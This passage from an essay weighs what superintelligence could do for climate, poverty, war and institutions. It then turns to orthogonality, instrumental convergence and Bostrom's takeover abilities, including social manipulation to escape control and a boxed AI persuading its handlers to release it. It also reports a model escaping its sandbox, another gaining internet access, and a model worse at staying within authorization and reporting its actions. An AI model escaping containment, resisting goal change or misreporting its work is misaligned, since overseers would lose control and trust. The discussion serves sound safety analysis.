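Cheaper technology could make the conflict of interests resemble the one over CFCs. Suppose a country could cut its emissions for $50 billion and prevent $400 billion of damage worldwide, only 2% of it within its own borders. The world would gain $350 billion, but the country would lose $42 billion, so it would have a reason to leave the effort to others. If better technology reduced the cost to $5 billion, the country would gain $3 billion and could act without any treaty. Something similar has started to happen with solar power, whose cost fell by about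 90% between 2010 and 2024. Amodei expects AI research on clean energy to have this effect, and he thinks it would make many objections to climate policy moot. Steel, cement and long flights still need similar breakthroughs.

Construction would take time even with excellent technology. A coal plant can run for 40 years. If owners replaced plants only when they wore out, and the plants' ages were evenly spread, three quarters of them would still be running after ten years. Because owners have already paid for their existing plants, they have a reason to switch sooner only if building and running a new plant costs less than running the old one.

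A superintelligence might also design machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Thermodynamics sets a minimum of about 120 kilowatt-hours per tonne, less than a tenth of what current machines use. Removing a year's fossil emissions with machines that reached this minimum would take about 15% of the world's electricity. This would be expensive but possible, and someone would have to pay for a benefit that everyone shares.

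Cheap technology can also create conflicts. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere might cool the planet for a few billion dollars a year, which many countries could afford on their own. But cold and hot countries may want different temperatures, and changes in rainfall could hurt some farmers. A superintelligence could predict these effects and propose compensation, but governments would still have to agree on who controls the temperature.

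### Rebound

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, doubt that better technology would be enough to protect the environment. When a factory becomes more efficient, its owners tend to produce more instead of just saving resources, which economists call the rebound effect. If each product needs half as much energy but people buy three times as many, energy use rises by 50%. They expect explosive growth from AI to overwhelm any savings in this way, and recommend caps on resource use and an economy that aims to provide enough for everyone.

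The argument is strong for land and materials, because a mine or a farm takes up space however well someone runs it. It is weaker for carbon dioxide, since solar and nuclear power produce very little. Britain's greenhouse gas emissions have more than halved since 1990 while its economy has grown by about four fifths, although part of the fall came from moving production abroad. Endangered species may therefore gain less from a superintelligence than the climate does, unless people also decide to leave them land.

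### Extreme poverty

The World Bank counted about 808 million people in extreme poverty in 2025, living on less than $3 a day. If they had $2 a day on average, bringing them up to the line would take about $300 billion a year, less than 0.2% of what the world produces at the same prices. The world is therefore already rich enough to end extreme poverty by giving money away, without any new discoveries.

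Delivering the money is harder. More than half of these people live in countries affected by conflict or instability, where a government may be unable to find them or unwilling to help, and officials or armed groups may take a share. An AI could identify poor households from phone and satellite data and detect some of the theft, but it could not make a ruler who benefits from the theft want to stop it.

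Growth would help more than permanent transfers, but economists still disagree about why some countries escaped poverty and others didn't. Amodei observes that several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century after their governments made a few good decisions, such as promoting exports. He suggests that AI advisers could do as well or better, and that new technology might add another 10%. He calls 20% growth a "dream scenario" and says it would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income in five to ten years.

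That timing is optimistic even if the growth happens. Income per person is about $2,000 in the region and about $13,000 in China. If the population keeps growing by 2.5% a year, 20% economic growth raises income per person by about 17% a year, and reaching China's current level takes 12 years. With 10% growth, it takes more than 26 years. Amodei also concedes that automation could prevent poor countries from growing the way the East Asian countries did, since cheap labor may be little advantage if robots elsewhere are cheaper.

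Amodei is somewhat skeptical that any AI could plan a whole economy, which he suspects is a bit like a chaotic system. Economists have argued since the 1920s that a central planner can't know what everyone wants and can make, because much of this emerges through prices and the choices people make over time. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson told Amodei that large companies such as Walmart are starting to understand consumers better than any decentralized process could. But a company can copy its rivals and buy at market prices, while a planner for the whole economy would have no rivals to copy and no market prices to use.

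### War between states

Wars are a different kind of problem, because the people who cause them often believe they will benefit. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 armed conflicts involving at least one government in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946. Most were civil wars, but the war between Russia and Ukraine caused more than half of all battle deaths.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when both lose something by fighting. Suppose North and South both claim territory worth 100. North has a 60% chance of winning a war over it, and fighting would lose North 15 and South 10, whoever won. North can expect 60 − 15 = 45 from a war, and South 40 − 10 = 30. Both would do better with any peaceful division that gives North between 45 and 70.

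North and South may fail to find a deal that avoids war if they disagree about who would win. If North puts its chances at 80%, it will insist on at least 65% of what is in dispute. If South thinks North's chances are only 40%, it will not let North have more than 50%. A superintelligence that both sides trusted could make a deal possible again by telling them the likely outcome. It would need accurate facts about both armies, but each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength or hide its weapons. A mediator that could keep secrets would help, as would better satellites and inspections.

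A shift in power is harder to deal with. Suppose North will have a new weapon next year that raises its chances to 95%. North could then expect 80 from a war, so it would leave South no more than 20, while South can expect 30 by fighting now. North could promise not to use its advantage, but South has no reason to believe the promise unless something will force North to keep it. AI could cause such a shift. Bostrom lists weapons that could safely disarm a nuclear power among the technologies a superintelligence would probably develop. A country that expected its rival to get them first would have a reason to strike early.

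Scientific ability might therefore make war more or less likely, depending on what it produces and who gets the results first. Social skill could help leaders find a bargain, design guarantees and retreat without humiliation. It would help less where the parties are fighting over something they consider indivisible, such as a holy site, or where a leader wants the war for its own sake.

### Amodei's forecasts compared

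The cases above roughly match the order of Amodei's confidence. The table gives his forecasts for the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives.

| Area | Forecast | How he qualifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Drug-resistant hospital infections could be stubborn |
| Health in the poorest countries | Perhaps half of the benefits of AI-driven medicine arrive | Needs a huge effort in aid and politics |
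| Climate change | Much cheaper ways to limit it | Technology isn't the only obstacle |
| Poverty | Developing economies grow by 20% a year | A goal to work for, not the default |
| Peace and democracy | No strong reason to expect AI to favor either | Depends on what people do |

Amodei trained as a biologist and calls himself an informed amateur in development economics, so some of the difference may come from what he knows best. But he also argues that intelligence has obviously high returns in inventing technology, while an economy is subject to many human constraints. He considers peace harder still, because AI can help both sides of a conflict. He has since repeated the point about distribution. The Korea Times' *Growth is really easy; it’s the distribution that’s hard* (2026) quotes him as saying that growth will come "very easily" with powerful AI, but that the distribution of wealth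 and political freedom will not. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei found it "deeply unclear" whether social and political systems are mature enough for the power AI will bring.

### Slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor think that even the forecasts for technology overestimate how quickly change will come. *Lab vs. Life* describes their argument, which divides the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people adopt the products, and organizations, laws and habits change to make good use of them. Each stage has its own speed limit, and better AI mainly speeds up the first.

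Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. Power stations appeared in the 1880s, but electric motors did not supply half of the power in American factories until about 1920. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them rearrange the whole factory. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes the economic historian Paul David, who blamed the delay largely on old factories that still worked too well to be worth replacing. A cleverer engineer could have designed the new layout in 1890, but that would not have made the old factories wear out sooner.

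Institutions can be slower to change than factories. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks. They also warn that some gains cancel out. If both sides in a lawsuit can write ten times as many documents, neither is better off.

How fast a technology spreads depends partly on who has to decide to adopt it. Amodei argues that individuals usually adopt new medicines and consumer goods eventually, while technologies that need a collective decision, such as nuclear power, can get stuck for decades. Mobile phones spread through sub-Saharan Africa without any campaign. COVID vaccines spread even faster, with more than eight billion doses given in about a year, but at the end of that year fewer than one in ten people in low-income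 countries had received a dose. A superintelligence could therefore change some things within a few years while leaving others almost unchanged.

A hospital can adopt AI widely without replacing its specialists. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but the magazine Prospect reports that it employs 55% more radiologists than it did then. The clinic's quick adoption is weak evidence against the view that AI spreads slowly, but the clinic still needed people to do the work that the models did not.

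### Problems without an agreed solution

The design theorist Horst Rittel and the urban planner Melvin Webber raised a more fundamental objection in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They called problems in mathematics and chess "tame" because everyone can tell when they are solved. They called social problems "wicked" because people can't agree on what the problem is or when it is finished, and solutions are better or worse rather than true or false. Planners also can't experiment freely, because a new highway changes people's lives even if it was a bad idea.

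Poverty was one of their examples. Defining the problem already means choosing a kind of solution, so someone who thinks that poor people lack skills will propose schools, and someone who blames the economy will propose jobs.

A superintelligence could make wicked problems such as poverty more tractable by showing which causes matter most and what each policy would probably do. People would still have to decide how much inequality is acceptable once nobody is hungry, but they can make progress without agreeing on a final solution. The share of the world's population in extreme poverty has fallen from more than 40% in 1990 to about 10%, even though there is no agreed definition of everything poverty involves.

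Evgeny Morozov used the word "solutionism" in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013) for the habit of recasting social questions as neat problems that technology can solve. Critics see the same habit in claims about superintelligence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi object to writers who treat AGI as a fix for all the flaws of human institutions. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that the promise to transform society is central to AI companies' pitch to investors, which doesn't make the promise false but is a good reason to ask for evidence.

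Past technological fixes have had mixed results. Peru gave laptops to children in hundreds of poor rural schools, and a randomized study found that their scores in mathematics and language did not improve. Samir Bhatt and colleagues estimated that mosquito nets accounted for 68% of the malaria cases that control measures prevented in Africa between 2000 and 2015. Nets could work without first fixing the health system, although someone had to pay for them and hand them out, while laptops needed teachers who knew how to use them.

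### Arrow's theorem

Some disagreements have no solution that is fair by every reasonable standard. Suppose that three equally large groups of voters rank three climate policies as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Carbon tax | Subsidies | No action |
| B | Subsidies | No action | Carbon tax |
| C | No action | Carbon tax | Subsidies |

Two thirds of the voters prefer the tax to subsidies, two thirds prefer subsidies to no action, and two thirds prefer no action to the tax. Whatever the government chooses, a majority would rather have something else.

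In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting methods can't avoid all such trouble. When there are at least three options, no method of combining people's rankings meets all of these conditions:

1. It produces a consistent collective ranking, whatever rankings people have.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
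3. The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
4. No single person's ranking always decides the result.

This is a theorem of logic, so more intelligence can't overcome it. It applies equally to parliaments and to the Habermas Machine, a mediation system that chooses between draft statements by simulated election.

However, the theorem only rules out a method that works for every possible set of rankings, and real opinions are often more orderly. If people can arrange the options on a line, such as from least to most spending, and each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favorite, majority voting gives a consistent result. Discussion seems to help. Christian List and colleagues found in 2013 that deliberation usually brought people's rankings closer to this pattern, especially on issues that had received little public attention. A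 good mediator could also find a fourth policy that most people prefer to the other three.

Arrow's conditions also use only people's rankings of the options, which leave out how strongly they feel. Bostrom suggested asking a superintelligence to estimate how we would judge different outcomes if we had much more time, memory and intelligence to think about them. Such estimates could include strength of feeling, and some disagreements might turn out to rest on mistakes. But two people might still disagree after thinking perfectly clearly. To decide between them, someone has to say how much one person's loss counts against another's gain, which is a question of values. Bostrom himself expects a superintelligence to answer ethical questions better than people do only insofar as those questions have correct answers.

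### Redesigning institutions

Kapoor and colleagues accept that institutions limit what AI can achieve but object to ending the discussion there. They criticize both people who expect superintelligence to remove every bottleneck and people who want to protect existing arrangements from change. If trials delay new drugs, Kapoor and colleagues would next ask how to make trials faster, for example by testing more drugs in computer simulations, and what the regulator would have to change to allow it. They want research on such questions to start now.

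The Montreal Protocol shows that good design can make an institution faster. A two-thirds vote is enough to tighten its limits on chemicals it already covers, and the decision binds even the countries that voted against it. Under most environmental treaties, each country must accept every change separately. An AI that knew law and history thoroughly could propose many such improvements, and simulations or small trials could show which ones work.

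*How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026) predicts the opposite, that using AI will gradually make civic institutions rigid and destroy their legitimacy. Institutions depend on cooperation, transparency and accountability, which the paper considers incompatible with how AI systems work. This seems too sweeping, since a court that uses AI to translate testimony need not become less accountable. But the danger is real where officials let AI make decisions that nobody can explain or appeal. People may then trust the institution less just when it needs their support for reform.

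Reform also needs the consent of those who benefit from the current rules. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its decisions, and all five must ratify an amendment to the UN Charter before it takes effect. Even if a superintelligence drafted a better charter, a single permanent member could block it.

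## Why the power to solve problems does not decide whose problems are solved

A superintelligence that could wipe out malaria would do so only if it had that goal, or if it obeyed people who did. In 2003, Bostrom was optimistic about superintelligence on this condition. One of his example machines has serving humanity as its highest goal and could end disease and poverty. Another, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, would turn the Earth into paperclip factories and resist any attempt to change that goal.

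### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called the principle behind these examples the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and "intelligence" here means only skill at predicting, planning and finding ways to reach a goal. As a small-scale example, if a programmer reverses the sign of a chess program's scores, the same search that found the best moves will find the worst.

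One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover moral truths, and that anyone who fully understood them would want to act on them. The philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate anyone would answer this objection, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. He argues that even if moral beliefs do motivate, an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or might plan brilliantly without the kind of understanding that moral truths require. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday and would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight pain on any other day. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning.

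The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. A programmer could write software with almost any fault, but we can't infer from this how often real software has a particular one. To conclude that superintelligence is dangerous, one also needs a premise about the goals that real training produces. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) supplies one by claiming that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. Computer scientist Ernest Davis's *Ethical guidelines for a superintelligence* (2015) disputes Bostrom's view that ethical behavior is especially hard to implement.

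Wrong goals would be dangerous partly because of what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so many different agents would pursue them. For example, an agent usually achieves more if it survives, and it is more likely to reach its present goals if nobody changes them. Bostrom made a similar point in 2003 when he wrote that a true friend would not choose to become someone who wants to hurt you. A superintelligence would therefore tend to keep its goal, whether that goal was friendly or faulty.

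### Can a machine reason its way to ethics?

Bostrom also expected a superintelligence to reason better than people about ethical questions, wherever those have correct answers. It could work out what people meant by a badly worded request. This helps only if the machine also acts on that understanding, since a swindler may understand what a victim wants and still cheat them. Bostrom therefore thought that the designers would have to make friendliness the machine's highest goal from the start.

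The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tried to show that the motive could come from learning itself. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Programmers can't fully specify a complex goal in advance. Even "make paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips that could never hold paper because the machine has used up all the paper.
2. The machine therefore has to learn its final goal. It does so by looking for coherence, meaning the best overall fit between its beliefs about the world and its possible goals.
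3. A coherent plan has to include the machine's future selves. Since software can copy and split itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant.
4. The same holds in the other direction. The machine's designers are its predecessors, their aims are part of its own, and those aims overlap with other people's.
5. Finding a coherent way to serve everyone's aims is ethical reasoning, or close to it.

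Step 4, which Petersen adds to ideas Bostrom already accepts, seems the weakest. People know that evolution shaped them to have children, but many use contraception without feeling that they have misunderstood their own goals. A machine could similarly understand why its designers built it and not care. Coherence may not be enough either. Petersen mentions Allan Gibbard's objection that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could try to maximize suffering.

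Petersen also concedes that the argument fails if a machine's goal is simple enough to write down, such as copying one precisely described paperclip. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, because several plausible claims all have to be true. Six independent claims, each 82% likely to be true, would have about a 30% chance of all being true. The other 70% includes cases in which developers deliberately make the machine ethical.

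### Six strategic abilities

The abilities that would make a superintelligence useful would also make it powerful. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, lists six of these abilities that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. The table's middle column gives peaceful uses for them, and the last column follows Bostrom.

| Ability | How it could help people | How it could bring power |
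|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Better research systems | Raising its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Planning a long campaign against a disease | Overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Persuading people to accept a vaccine | Winning support and escaping human control |
| Hacking | Finding software flaws so that owners can fix them | Taking money, hardware and infrastructure |
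| Technology research | New drugs and clean energy | Military force and surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Paying for clinics | Paying for a takeover |

These are advantages over other agents, so they bring much less power if rivals have them too. A machine, company or country would gain the most from a long lead.

Building an AI without social skills might not help for long, because if it was good at AI research, it could develop them itself. Isolation might not be enough either. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that a superintelligence limited to text communication might persuade its handlers to release it.

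### Alignment in late 2026

Whether anyone could safely use such a system depends on alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the aims that its makers or users intend. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but confirmed in late September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within what users had authorized and one of reporting what it had done. OpenAI released a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The case shows that a newer model can be less well aligned than an older one.

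Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" to new situations, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026), also from Anthropic, reports some success in getting training to generalize in older models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehavior on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training it directly on cases like the test's improved its score but not its results in separate audits. Generalization would matter even more for a superintelligence, which would have options that no training example covered.

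Companies also try to contain models whose alignment they don't trust. Heath (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

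OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation. OpenAI calls that an aspiration because each new level of ability brings behavior that is hard to foresee. This admission is more informative than companies' assurances, since companies have an interest in appearing careful.

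### A system that obeys perfectly

If researchers solve these problems and build a superintelligence that does exactly what its owners intend, some of the concern would shift from the orthogonality thesis to the owners' goals. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that one of the main risks was that the creators might build the machine to serve only themselves or whoever paid for it.

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation, which limits what they can do. In August 1991, for example, a group of Soviet officials tried to seize power, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this limit by replacing the soldiers and officials who might refuse. A perfectly obedient system would be the worst kind in this respect, because it would never refuse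 an order.

Most people could be left out even if nobody seized power and the AI worked as intended. Suppose that a company's AI can develop either a treatment for which 1,000 people would each pay $1 million, or a malaria drug for which 100 million people could each pay $2. The first would bring in $1 billion and the second $200 million. A company that wanted the most revenue would choose the first.

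Bostrom hoped that abundance would make sharing easy. If the economy grew a thousandfold and its owners gave away 1% of the output, they would be giving away ten times what the whole world produces today. But people already decline to share when it would cost them little, as the persistence of extreme poverty shows. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) argues that everyone alive should get a share of the benefits, because everyone bears the risk. People would still need a way to enforce that claim on the owners.

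### Build it soon, prohibit it or limit it

In 2003 Bostrom concluded that people should develop superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He reasoned that if it is feasible, someone will eventually build it, so people will have to take that risk at some point. A friendly superintelligence could then protect them from other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology. Suppose that superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology 10%. If superintelligence comes first and removes the other danger, the total risk is 20%. If nanotechnology comes first, it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. But the argument assumes that superintelligence is equally risky whenever it arrives. If the delay lowered its risk to 10%, the total would be 19%, and waiting would be slightly safer.

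In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) accounts for the benefits of waiting and sums up the result as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would move quickly until they had a system capable of becoming a superintelligence, then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. He expects safety research to progress fastest during that pause, because researchers could finally test the real system.

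Bostrom's paper compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and the average person has about 40 years left. If success raised that to 1,400 years, launching superintelligence would increase life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, and Bostrom goes on to allow for this reluctance to gamble with their lives. He doesn't present 97% as an acceptable risk.

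The calculation also counts only people alive now. *Superintelligence 27* notes that Bostrom's 2014 book already said this perspective favors speed. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's new paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, accelerationist and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter predicted that people would use its slogans as a general argument for acceleration. Bostrom replied that, all things considered, he does not endorse counting only people alive now, and that he was examining one part of a complicated question.

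Others want governments to prohibit superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Public support matters even if the scientific condition is met, because a safe system could still serve only a few people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, want a global ban that also covers the necessary computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms, though Bostrom notes that they seem to favor building superintelligence eventually.

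A less drastic option is to build narrower systems, such as the Scientist AI that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed. Such systems would reduce the danger from the machine's own goals, but a small group could still use their answers to gain power.

Leading companies have recently proposed limits of their own. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Enforcing such a limit would require measuring ability above the human level, which current tests do badly.

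On the same day, Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Bostrom likes this kind of voluntary pause because it needs no new authority and ends when competitors catch up. That also means it can't last long, as he estimates that the current leader is a few months ahead at most.

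### How much safety a delay has to buy

An example with invented numbers shows what the disagreement about timing depends on. Suppose a superintelligence built today has a 20% chance of killing all 8 billion people, and otherwise prevents 30 million deaths a year, about half of the current total. Waiting ten years instead changes the risk to $q$.

Building now has an 80% chance of preventing 300 million deaths during those ten years, so waiting costs 240 million lives on average. Waiting is still better if

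$$(0.20 - q) \times 8{,}000 \text{ million} > 240 \text{ million}$$

which is true if it lowers the risk by more than three percentage points.

| Risk after ten years | Expected lives saved by the change in risk | Expected lives lost by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 240 million | Wait |
| 17% | 240 million | 240 million | Equal |
| 19% | 80 million | 240 million | Build now |
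| 22% | −160 million | 240 million | Build now |

The starting risk makes surprisingly little difference. For a ten-year wait to be worthwhile, it would have to lower the risk by 1.9 percentage points if the risk started at 50%, and by 3.6 points if it started at 5%. The choice depends mostly on how much waiting would lower the risk, but also on whose lives count. Someone who gave equal weight to 80 billion future people, who would never live if humanity died out, would wait for a reduction of less than 0.3 points.

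Nobody knows how much a delay would improve safety, and the case in the last row of the table is a real possibility. Bostrom warns that a pause could shift development to less careful companies or secret military programs. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause, causing AI to advance dangerously fast once it ended.

Bostrom's own model gives the best waiting time as

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0\,(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}$$

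where $p_0$ is the starting risk, $r$ the rate at which safety research reduces it, $m_0$ today's death rate and $m_1$ the death rate after a successful launch. A negative result means launching at once. Suppose that the starting risk is 50% and an average person has 40 years left. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years, by which time the risk is 19%. If it halves each year, 3.9 years is enough. If it falls by only a hundredth each year, waiting costs more than it gains.

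The best time to launch a superintelligence also differs from person to person. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, someone who expects to live another 60 years should want to wait almost 13 years, but someone with ten years left should want to wait only four months. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) similarly finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than is rational for humanity. An elderly head of a company or government could therefore have good personal reasons to launch a superintelligence years before most people would want it launched.
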